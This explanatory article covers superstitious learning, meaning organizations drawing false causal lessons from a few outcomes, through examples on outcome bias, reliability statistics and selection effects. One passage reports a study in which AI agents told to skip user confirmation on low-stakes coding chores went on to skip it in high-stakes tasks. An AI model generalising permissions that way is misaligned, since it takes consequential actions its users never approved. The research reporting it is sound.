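# Superstitious learning: how organizations that rely on AI draw false lessons from a few high-stakes episodes

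## What superstitious learning is and how an organization comes to it

In superstitious learning, an organization acts, sees a result and becomes confident that it knows the cause, but is mistaken. A firm may credit a new sales policy for profits that came from a better market, or an army may credit a tactic for a victory it owed to the enemy's mistakes. People inside the organization have trouble noticing, because learning a false lesson feels the same as learning a true one. Scholars of organizations have written about the problem since the 1970s. It now also applies to AI systems that write down lessons, retrieve them and act on them.

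The classic example of superstitious learning comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Hungry pigeons got food for five seconds at a time, typically every fifteen seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds still developed distinct rituals. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. After he stopped the food, one bird that had learned to hop sideways did so more than 10,000 times before the habit faded. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

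Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They disputed this reading because their birds ended up pecking at the wall by the feeder just before food came, even though most had been doing something else during the early deliveries. The case for superstitious learning in organizations does not depend on which reading of the pigeon experiments is correct.

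### The definition, and how organizations fall into the error

The usual definition comes from Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988). Superstitious learning occurs when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but the organization is wrong about how its actions are connected to their outcomes. The definition requires confidence, so it doesn't cover a firm that admits it doesn't know why its sales rose.

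Schulz (2001) tentatively traces the term "superstitious learning" to a 1975 book by Lave and March. In the same year, Schulz writes, March and Olsen described organizational learning as a cycle that can break in four places. Rigid rules may stop people from acting on what they have learned. A staff unit may find a good solution that the wider organization never adopts. Sometimes nobody can establish what happened or why. In superstitious learning, the break is between the organization and the outside world, and the organization learns from a response it did not cause.

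Levitt and March write that technicians working with a new machine easily form superstitious beliefs about how it behaves. They also write that firms promote managers who have performed well, and that these managers reach the top with partly superstitious confidence, so they overestimate how much they can control their firms' risks. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön report March's suggestion that such lessons appeal to managers because they support a comforting belief in managerial control.

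Other examples depend on how an organization defines success. Almost any routine meets the target in very good times or when targets are low, and none does in very bad times. Moving targets can be similarly misleading. If a firm's sales fluctuate around a flat level and it sets each quarter's target at the previous quarter's figure, it will beat the target about half the time whatever it does, and each hit or miss will seem to show whether its latest policy worked. If every firm in an industry aims at the industry average, some firms stay above their target for years and others stay below.

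In all these cases, the result is weak evidence about the action. An organization that always succeeds becomes committed to whatever routines it happened to start with, while one that always fails keeps switching routines in search of one that works. Both have a strong sense that they are learning. Levitt and March reviewed other scholars' case studies and models, so their examples show how the error can arise but not how often it does.

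Rare, costly events make superstitious learning worse because they supply few observations. Levitt and March add that disputes over responsibility and legal liability make those few harder to interpret. Maurizio Zollo later extended the idea to rare strategic decisions such as corporate acquisitions. Levitt and March still insist that organizations do learn, and *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* credits March's 1991 model with showing that an organized group can learn even where causes are unclear.

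### The learning loop

An organization that learns from experience makes a decision, sees the result, judges it, writes a lesson, stores and spreads the lesson, and acts again. It can make an error at every step. In an invented example, an army unit raids a compound at night through the back gate and returns without losses.

1. Decide. The commander picks the hour and the gate on the strength of beliefs about the guards. If nobody records those beliefs, or the odds the staff gave the plan, later reviewers have no forecast to compare with the result and will reconstruct one in hindsight.
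2. See a result. Part of any result is noise, the part that comes from chance and would differ if the unit ran the same raid again. Perhaps a guard had fallen asleep. There may also be outcome ambiguity, or doubt about whether the raid succeeded at all, if the man the unit came for had left the day before.
3. Judge it. The usual error is outcome bias: the staff rate the plan by the absence of losses instead of by what the commander knew beforehand.
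4. Write a lesson. Someone turns the raid into a rule, "use the back gate". The rule may name the wrong cause, since darkness may have done the work, and it may claim too much, since other compounds have other gates.
5. Store and spread it. Routines, as Levitt and March put it, pass on "the lessons, but not the history". An officer elsewhere receives the rule without the sleeping guard. If she hears it from several colleagues, she may take a single raid for several.
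6. Act again. The unit now always uses the back gate and never finds out how the front would have served. An early loss can have the opposite effect, leading the unit to avoid a good option for so long that it never discovers the option was good. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

### Good decisions and good results

To judge a raid or any other action fairly, a reviewer has to separate the quality of the decision from the quality of the result. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe a man of 55 with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the physician knows only these odds, the decision to operate is equally good whether the man dies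 or recovers. Baron and Hershey quote Edwards, a decision theorist, who held that the evaluation must rest on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

Another invented example, about shipping, shows all four combinations. A ship loaded with fruit is ready to leave, and a reliable forecast puts the chance of a storm at 30%. Waiting a day would spoil $20,000 of fruit, while sailing into the storm would do $500,000 of damage. The expected cost of sailing is 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000, so waiting is a much better decision.

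| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision: wait** | The storm comes and the ship is safe in port. | The storm never comes and the fruit has spoiled for nothing. |
| **Bad decision: sail** | The storm never comes and the ship arrives on time. | The storm comes and damages the ship. |

The statistician Mark Otto names the four cells in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). A good decision is a deserved win if it turns out well and a bad beat if it turns out badly. A bad decision is dumb luck if it turns out well and just deserts if it turns out badly. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices the flaw in the decision. In the shipping example, dumb luck is also the normal result of recklessness. Seven times in ten, the captain who sails arrives on time, while the captain who waits loses $20,000 for no visible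 benefit, so a company that judges its captains on one voyage will usually prefer the one who decided badly.

Results do carry some information. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. Results from a series of similar decisions also help correct the estimated odds. If storms arrived on eight of ten days with a 30% forecast, the shipping company would have good reason to doubt its forecaster.

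Real decisions can be hard to place in the table. Otto recalls a dry year in which duck counts were low but the model that guided hunting regulations still prescribed a generous season. The technical team followed the model, largely to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. The team learned afterwards that none of the regulatory teams had used the full season allowed. Otto does not settle whether this was a good decision or dumb luck. The policy that people carried out was also slightly stricter than the one on paper, so an organization could easily draw a lesson about the written policy from the results of the stricter one.

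### What counts as an AI-driven organization

An organization is AI-driven if AI systems make or shape its operating decisions, or write and retrieve its lessons. Such organizations vary widely in how much they depend on AI.

Some staffs rely on AI lightly, using language models, which produce text, as an aid to their own work. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reported that the US Department of Defense launched a version of OpenAI's chatbot in August 2026 for work involving controlled unclassified information. Using AI for planning brings it closer to the decision itself. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The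 Digital Age*, accepts that AI can support and even emulate parts of operational planning but warns against relying on it uncritically. When software drafts the plans, the commander still chooses among them, but the software has partly determined the options.

Businesses run by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are at the far end. The start-up Andon Labs has opened several as experiments. At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). People greet the customers and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs says the shop has no human "decision-makers", although the company formally employs its two full-time workers. In a business like this, most of what the organization can learn about running itself depends on what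 the agent retains.

An AI agent may retain very little of its own history. Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm on Google's Gemini model. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that in under a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. Once an old order dropped out of the window, the agent had no record of placing it.

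### Two ways an AI system can learn from an episode

The common remedy for such forgetting is agent memory, which is text that an agent saves from earlier runs and reads before later ones. When a run ends, the software gives a language model a record of the run and an instruction to write down what to remember. The software stores the answer and places it in the context window when a similar task comes up. The model itself doesn't change. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) lists several such systems. Reflexion keeps an agent's written reflections on failed attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures. ReasoningBank draws lessons from both successes and failures but uses a different writing instruction for each, so the outcome of the run determines what kind of lesson the model is asked to write.

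The notes an AI agent saves can contain false lessons as well as true ones. *Is this machine playing? (2026)* describes agents that learn by keeping notes in memory files. After thirty hours of experience, some of them performed worse than agents with none, and the researchers suspect that false beliefs in the notes were the cause. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Agents can also apply a lesson beyond the situation it came from. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) found that when users asked agents to skip confirmation on low-stakes coding chores, the agents later skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks too.

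Levitt and March noticed in the expert systems of the 1980s that even accurate recall has a drawback. People who forget a rule or apply it badly occasionally stumble on something better, and software that retrieves the rule every time removes those accidental experiments.

The other way to learn changes the model's weights, the often billions of numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt and adjust the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. In a simple version, each adjustment is proportional to the attempt's score minus the average score. The formula doesn't account for why an attempt scored well, so a lucky success strengthens the actions before it just as a deserved one does, much as Skinner supposed that food had strengthened whatever his pigeons were doing. Good and bad luck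 largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but they have little chance to when the model is trained on the record of four raids or two mergers.

The two kinds of learning also differ in how easily people can undo them. A manager can open a memory file, find the sentence about the back gate, and add a date to it, qualify it or delete it. A lesson in the model's weights isn't stored as a sentence that someone can find and edit, and every copy of that version of the model has it.

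## How much a few outcomes can show

Before an organization stores a lesson in a memory file or a model's weights, it needs to know roughly how strongly past episodes support that lesson. The calculation is simple when each result is either a success or a failure. A few successes usually support much less than people conclude from them, but a single failure can sometimes settle a question.

### Three successes out of three

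Suppose that the army unit from the earlier example goes on to raid three compounds through the back gate, and all three raids succeed. The staff want to know whether the method works nine times in ten or only six times in ten. If its true success rate is 0.9, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If the true rate is 0.6, the chance is 0.216. Statisticians call the first number divided by the second a likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the data favour one explanation over another:

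(0.9 / 0.6)³ = 0.729 / 0.216 ≈ 3.4

The three raids therefore favour the higher rate by only 3.4 to 1. The staff's conclusions should also depend on their earlier beliefs, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this likelihood ratio. An officer who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 77% chance. A colleague who had given it a 10% chance should move only to 27%, and so should still expect the lower rate.

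A failure on the fourth raid would also reverse this evidence. It has a probability of 0.1 under the higher rate and 0.4 under the lower, so it would divide the ratio by four. The record of three successes and one failure would then slightly favour the lower rate.

Three successes in three raids through the back gate are consistent with a wide range of true success rates. A method that succeeds only 37% of the time would still produce three successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 5% standard, the record rules out only rates below about 37%. If raids through the front gate succeed 80% of the time, three in a row would also succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The perfect record is therefore very little reason to think the back gate is the better way in.

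Even 3.4 to 1 is generous, because it assumes that the raids are independent and that the staff score them correctly. If all three compounds belonged to one garrison that was short of men that month, the raids tended to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case they amount to one observation, and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Lenient scoring weakens the evidence too. If the staff record one failure in five as a success, a true success rate of 0.9 appears as 0.92 and one of 0.6 appears as 0.68. Three recorded successes then favour the higher rate by about 2.5 to 1.

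### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Engineers who must show that a device is reliable face the same problem and have a standard calculation for it. Call the true reliability R. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To demonstrate a reliability of 95%, the engineers need a flawless record so long that a device with a reliability of 95% or less would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

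0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

They need 59 trials without a failure. For 99% reliability the same calculation gives 298.1, so they need 299.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Here, "95% confidence" means that the procedure would pass a device that falls short of the standard at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a device that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the standard. That chance also depends on what the engineers had reason to think before the test, just as the officers' beliefs about the gate depended on what they had reason to think beforehand.

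After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3%. To show 95% reliability at the same confidence level, engineers need 59 trials if they allow no failures and 93 if they allow one.

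Few organizations will ever have that many outcomes for their most important decisions. A company that buys four firms a year would need almost fifteen years to make 59 acquisitions. By then its managers, its markets and its way of buying firms would have changed, so the early deals would be weak evidence about the later ones. Statistical methods that use data from similar cases can reduce the number needed, but three good results are still far too few to demonstrate reliability.

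### Picking the winner out of many

In the discussion so far, the staff chose the method first and then looked at its results. Organizations often do the reverse. Headquarters reviews many units, notices one with outstanding results and asks what that unit did.

Suppose 20 units each try a different method on three raids, and every raid has a 50% chance of success whatever the method. Each unit has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding all three times. The chance that none of the 20 does so is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 93%. On average, two or three units will have perfect records that seem to support their methods, even though the methods have no effect.

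Selection like this removes almost all the value of the evidence. If headquarters picked a unit in advance, three successes would favour a success rate of 0.9 over a rate of 0.5 by 5.8 to 1. If it learns only that the best of 20 units had three successes, the ratio falls to about 1.07 to 1. Some unit would almost certainly have a perfect record if every method worked 90% of the time, but the chance would still be 93% if every method were worthless and succeeded half the time. Headquarters would learn much more by collecting the records of all 20 units, including those nobody singled out for praise, and counting the perfect ones. It should expect about 15 if the methods work and two or three if they don't.

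Books about great companies also usually start from the winners. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) ranked the performance of US companies from 1965 to 2008 by percentile and compared the real records with those that a Markov chain would generate. A Markov chain is a random process in which the odds of the next step depend only on the present position. In this model, a firm near the top one year has better than average odds of being near the top the next year, but all firms in the same position face the same odds, and none has a lasting advantage of its own.

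How strongly a run of good years counts against luck depends on the benchmark. Among 6,000 hypothetical firms, if each year's ranking were random and independent of the last, the expected number that stayed in the top tenth throughout would be 600 after one year, 60 after two and well under one after six. Six such years in a row would therefore be hard to attribute to luck. If instead a firm in the top tenth had an even chance of being there again the next year, about 38 firms would stay there for five years by luck alone, and a run would have to reach 15 years before the expected number of lucky firms fell below 0.05.

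The number of years of data on each firm also affects how impressive repeated success is. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post on managerial economics, reports figures from an earlier version of the work, in which 45 of 865 companies with at least 11 years of data ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If each company had exactly 11 years of data and each year's ranking were an independent random draw, about two would do so, far fewer than 45. With 20 years each, about 37 would, which is not far below 45.

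In the published study, Henderson and colleagues found more long-lasting high performers than their chance process would produce, so luck doesn't explain all of them, though it may explain any particular one. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years and found that only a very small minority performed at a superior level, and that they very rarely kept it up for long. Most managers looking for a model to copy will therefore find records too short to distinguish from chance.

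Passing that test would still not prove that the managers were skilled. A firm can win its first big contract by luck and then use the money and reputation to win others, so a run of ten good years may stem from one piece of luck. In *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013) call this process cumulative advantage and argue that anyone who infers ability from a long run of success has to allow for it. They propose a Bayesian estimate that does so.

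### Why the best record may not belong to the most skilled

The unit with the best results may not be the one most likely to be the best. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed this with a model in which one success makes the next more likely, and the strength of this effect varies from one performer to another. Where the effect is strong, extreme records are common and are weak evidence of skill. The common-sense allowance for luck, which is to discount every record a little, doesn't correct for this because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

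In a simplified example, half of 1,000 business units are skilled and half are not. Nine hundred of the units, half of them skilled, each work on ten separate contracts. The skilled units complete 80% of their contracts and the unskilled units complete 50%. In each of the other 100 units, also half skilled, all ten contracts depend on a single client, and a coin toss decides whether they all succeed or all fail.

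| Contracts completed | Skilled units | Unskilled units | Share skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 136 | 20 | 87% |
| 9 of 10 | 121 | 4 | 96% |
| 10 of 10 | 73 | 25 | 74% |

A unit with more contracts, up to nine out of ten, is more likely to be skilled. A unit with all ten is less likely to be skilled than one with nine, because half of the units with a single client get all ten regardless of skill. A head office would therefore do worse by promoting managers with perfect records than by promoting those with nine out of ten.

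Repeated rounds of selection do not necessarily separate skill from luck. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, models each performer's result as skill plus noise and removes those with poor results. The average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall when luck persists from one period to the next and occasionally takes extreme values. Eventually only people with enormous luck survive, and skill adds too little to their results to affect who remains.

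These results depend on their assumptions. If every unit faced the same independent risks, the one with ten successes would be the best choice. A head office therefore needs to know whether its top performers work under unusual conditions, such as one dominant client, heavy borrowing or a single adversary, that would make a very good record and a very bad one equally likely.

### Learning from samples of one or fewer

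All of these calculations count an episode only as a success or a failure. People who take part in a raid or a merger see far more than that, and a school of organizational research holds that they can learn from it. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for organizations that have had very few cases to learn from. One is to experience the few real events more richly. The other is to simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or that people can only imagine. The "or fewer" in the title refers to this second strategy.

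*Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) divides the first strategy into three practices. People can pay attention to more aspects of an event as it unfolds, asking what it means and how their own response is changing what they believe. They can collect more interpretations from more kinds of people. And they can judge the result by more than one set of preferences, since members of an organization often disagree about what they wanted.

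For the night raid, close attention would mean noting when each guard moved and what the commander saw when he chose to go on. The scout and the driver would offer different interpretations, the scout crediting the darkness and the driver the quiet road behind the compound. The officers' preferences also differ. The operations officer counts the raid as a success because nobody was hurt, while the intelligence officer counts it as a failure because the wanted man had gone. Each of these could keep the staff from taking "use the back gate" as the lesson. If the log shows that the guard at the front was asleep as well, the staff can learn from this single raid that the gate probably made no difference.

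Detailed observation can partly make up for having few episodes, because the causes at work in one episode leave traces that people can examine directly. Air accident investigators can find a cracked turbine blade after a single crash. But detailed observation of one episode cannot show how often something happens or how often a method succeeds, which depends on many episodes. A unit with a hundred careful notes about one night still cannot learn from them how often guards fall asleep.

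#### Near misses and imagined histories

Near misses can help an organization estimate how often disasters happen, because they are more common than disasters. Suppose an airline has had no collisions in ten years but 30 near-collisions. The absence of collisions alone shows only that the expected number per decade is probably no higher than about three. If the airline also knew that there is one collision for every hundred near-collisions, it could estimate 0.3 per decade. But if there were one for every ten, the estimate would be three, and the airline cannot learn the ratio from its own record because it has had no collisions.

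Near misses also have an ambiguity that more data doesn't remove. March and colleagues observed that when a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, the event shows both that the danger is real and that the airline's pilots can cope with it. Managers can therefore disagree about whether the same event is a warning or proof that the system works.

An organization can learn more from an episode by constructing hypothetical histories, which treat what happened as one draw from a range of possible outcomes and try to describe the rest. For example, deterrence held in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which counts as a success in a tally of outcomes, but a historian who examines where a ship's captain or a pilot could have acted differently may conclude that the risk of war was high. War games and computer simulations similarly explore the possible outcomes of battles that nobody has fought.

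The weakness of this method is that the imagined cases come from the beliefs of the people who imagine them. A staff that simulates 10,000 raids will get a very precise answer, but if the program assumes that guards at back gates are inattentive, every simulated raid will reflect that assumption. Simulation can show what follows from a belief and which assumptions matter most, but it adds no observations of real guards.

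#### What the research on rare events adds

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* acknowledges that the methods it describes do not guarantee valid knowledge, consistent agreement, better performance or even survival. Later researchers have mostly studied the conditions under which these methods help. In *Experiencing the Improbable*, Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009) distinguish between viewing a rare event as a low frequency and viewing it as an occasion that people find striking and need to make sense of. Much of the disagreement about small samples comes from this difference, since an organization can learn a great deal about itself from an event that adds almost nothing to an estimate of a success rate.

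The roof of the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum collapsed onto the collection during a snowstorm in 2003. *Learning Through Rare Events*, which draws on interviews and archives, argues that the museum learned "through" the collapse more than "from" it. The emergency exposed weaknesses and showed staff what they could do, and over a series of such interruptions they became better at interpreting events, working with others and reorganizing. None of this required estimating how often roofs collapse. This kind of learning is also hard to get badly wrong, because the museum was finding out about its own abilities and had less need to work out which of its past actions had caused a result.

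Learning about causes is harder, for reasons William Starbuck lists in *Perspective—Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*. People notice so many peculiarities and outside influences in a rare event that they may decide it has nothing to teach the organization. Uncertainty also leads them to think wishfully, rely on earlier beliefs and play to an audience. Following the advice to gather rich detail can add to the problem, because the more details a report contains, the easier it is for each reader to find some that fit what he already thought.

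Collecting several interpretations should protect against this, provided that somebody has the standing to bring them together. Beck and Plowman assign that work to middle managers, who hear from both the front line and the top and who should draw out conflicting views early and combine them later. They argue that learning from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 may have been impeded because middle managers were absent from the process. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a theoretical model and one disaster, so it is open to the same doubts as any other lesson from a single case.

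Rerup and Zbaracki (2021), in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, use two standards for judging what an organization has learned. Learning is valid if it helps people to understand, predict and control events, and reliable if the understanding is public, stable and shared. Learning can meet one standard without the other. A unit that keeps five explanations of its raid may be closer to the truth but unable to train recruits. Settling on the back gate would give it a clear doctrine, but that doctrine may be false. In these terms, superstitious learning that has spread through an organization is reliable without being valid. Rerup and Zbaracki object that earlier models left out conflict and politics, which often determine whose explanation the organization adopts.

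Organizations also have to choose which reports to keep. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (Maslach et al., 2018) argues that what looks like noise can help people interpret a rare event. That is a reason to keep unclear or apparently irrelevant reports at least until someone has compared them with others, though keeping them gives reviewers more material in which to find accidental patterns.

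### When a single episode is decisive

Some questions can be answered from a few trials, without a detailed description of each. Suppose a supplier claims that its safety valve fails once in 10,000 uses, but an engineer thinks the rate is closer to 1 in 10. The valve then fails on its first use. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.0001, so this one failure favours the engineer's figure by 1,000 to 1.

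If the valve had worked, the staff would have learned almost nothing. The chance of a success is 0.9999 on the supplier's figure and 0.9 on the engineer's, a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. It would take 66 successes in a row to favour the supplier's figure as strongly as the single failure favours the engineer's. Evidence is strong when one of the explanations makes the result nearly impossible. A failure is nearly impossible if the supplier is right, but a success is likely under either figure.

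A dispute of this kind preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had returned from all 24 earlier flights. That record favoured the managers' figure by only 1.3 to 1, too little to confirm it. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1.

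Fairly small samples can also refute less extreme claims. *Value of Small Sample Sizes in Rapid Cycle QI*, on quality improvement in health care, gives the example of a hospital that believes its staff correctly reconcile medication, checking each patient's list of drugs, in 80% of cases. Reviewers pull 20 charts and find that the staff did so in only 10. If the true rate were 80%, a result this bad or worse would occur about three times in a thousand. The 20 charts are enough to show that the hospital has a problem, although 20 perfect charts would not have demonstrated even 90% reliability.

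A single success can also be decisive when the rival belief is that success is impossible. One aircraft that takes off and lands refutes the view that no such machine can fly. It does not show that the machine flies safely, and organizations go wrong when they conclude that something is safe because it worked once.

Strong earlier evidence still counts after a decisive failure. If thousands of tests had made the supplier's figure 10,000 times more credible than the engineer's, it would still be 10 times more credible after one failure, and the staff would do better to look for a damaged part or a mistake in the installation. A failure can also refute a claimed rate without identifying a cause. Challenger's loss showed that the shuttle was much more dangerous than managers had said, but investigators had to study the wreckage, the films and the design to trace the loss to a seal in one of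 the booster rockets.

### Superstition as the price of learning

When an organization has only a few trials to learn from, a stricter rule for adopting methods leads it to adopt fewer worthless ones but reject more good ones. Suppose the unit adopts a new method only if it succeeds three times out of three. It will adopt a worthless method, one that succeeds half the time, in 12.5% of cases, and reject a method that works 90% of the time in 27% of cases. If it requires five successes out of five, it will adopt the worthless method only 3% of the time but reject the good one 41% of the time. Requiring 59 clean trials would prevent nearly all false lessons, but the organization would also miss most of the true ones.

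In *Superstition and belief as inevitable by-products of an adaptive learning strategy* (2007), the biologists Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier use this trade-off to explain why superstition exists. They compare a learning animal to a statistician choosing a significance level. An animal that accepts weak evidence will see patterns that aren't there, which they treat as superstition, while one that insists on strong evidence will overlook real patterns, which they call ignorance. The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does, and for any animal that learns from coincidences, it allows some superstition. Beck and Forstmeier add that experience makes correct judgments more likely, and that people can also ask whether a supposed cause has any means of producing the effect. Their model is verbal, so it explains why the trade-off exists but doesn't predict how much superstition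 to expect.

Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, use a mathematical model to argue that natural selection can favour a response that is usually mistaken, as long as it occasionally brings a large benefit. For example, an animal that hears the grass rustle should flee whenever the chance of a predator multiplied by the harm avoided exceeds the harm of running. If being caught is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless flight, the animal should run whenever the chance is above 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, it will run for nothing 99 times out of 100 and still be better off than an animal that waits to be sure.

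A third model, by the biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt, accounts for what a learner may give up by testing a belief. It works like a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, where each pull brings both a payoff and some information. Each time, an individual with a lucky charm has to choose between doing what seems best so far and testing whether the charm makes a difference. One result, as Inside Science explains it, is that people who begin by believing in a charm become more likely to realize it doesn't work the more often they carry it, while people who doubted it at first may have enough good luck over many trials to start believing. The learner in the model can end up with a false belief even though it makes the best use of the information it has.

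These models show why it can be reasonable for an organization to act on thin evidence. A unit that adds a $1,000 precaution after one bad raid is making a sound decision if the precaution has a 5% chance of preventing a $100,000 loss, because the expected saving is $5,000. The precaution will be useless nineteen times out of twenty, and an outsider who saw only those cases might call the unit superstitious.

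The defence is weaker for the decisions that give organizations the most trouble. It works best where acting on a false belief does little harm and failing to act on a true one does great harm, as with the rustling grass. With a merger or a change of military doctrine, either error does serious harm, so the argument does not generally justify erring on the side of belief. Evolution also favours what works on average over many animals and generations, but a company may not survive its first large mistake.

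The models also justify what the animal does, not what an organization believes. A bird that runs from the grass cannot also note that there was probably nothing there, but an organization can record its doubts about a method it still uses. An army unit, for example, can keep using the back gate because nobody has a better idea, while recording that the method has been used in three raids, that one guard was asleep and that no one has tried the front.

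## How organizations misread their own successes

People in organizations often treat a few successes as strong evidence for a method. They judge decisions by their results, count unclear results as successes, and gain more confidence than competence from each new episode. The evidence for the first tendency comes from experiments and sport, while the evidence for the other two comes largely from one study of bank mergers.

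### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias with the bypass operation described earlier and other cases like it. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 short accounts of medical decisions, including the odds the decision-maker knew. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some accounts were identical except for the result. When a physician chose the bypass and the patient lived, the average rating was 0.85, and when the patient died it was −0.05. Over all the matched pairs, students rated the successes 0.70 higher. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

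A medical result might still be a clue to something the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it 7.5 if he gambled and won and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They gave his choice 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when he learned that it would have won.

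Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend the habit of judging decisions by their results, which usually serves them well because bad results often do follow from bad decisions. A result may also draw attention to the arguments that fit it, so that after a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to operating than it did before. Baron and Hershey found this shift when a physician had decided on surgery but not when the patient had, so it can explain only part of the bias.

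In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publicly registering their predictions. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was larger when the physician had made the decision (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86), and both gaps were larger than in the original experiment. The replication used a single medical case. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

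People in the two experiments also had different views on whether the outcome of a decision should affect how it is rated. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said it should not. Only 44 people in the replication took that view, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the outcome should definitely count. Those 44 still rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. An organization that wants its reviewers to ignore luck may therefore have to persuade many of them that they should, and even those who agree will probably need help doing it.

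### Coaches and one-point losses

The economists Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, looked for the same bias among coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league. Unlike students rating imaginary surgeons, these coaches have something at stake. A coach picks five players to start each game and can change them for the next one. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports that the study covered more than 20,000 games and that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, published by the economists' university, BYU, reports a wider gap, with coaches making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses.

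A coach whose team loses by 20 points has good reason to try other players. A coach whose team loses by one point has little more reason to do so than a coach whose team wins by one, because the teams played about equally well and a single late shot could have reversed the result. The economists checked this against the teams' other games and found that teams that had won by a point and teams that had lost by a point had nearly identical winning percentages over the five games before or after. Yet the chance of a change jumps at the line between winning and losing. If coaches responded only to how well their teams had played, it would rise gradually from big wins to big losses. Coaches are therefore reacting to luck at that line, since the games on either side of it differ almost entirely by chance.

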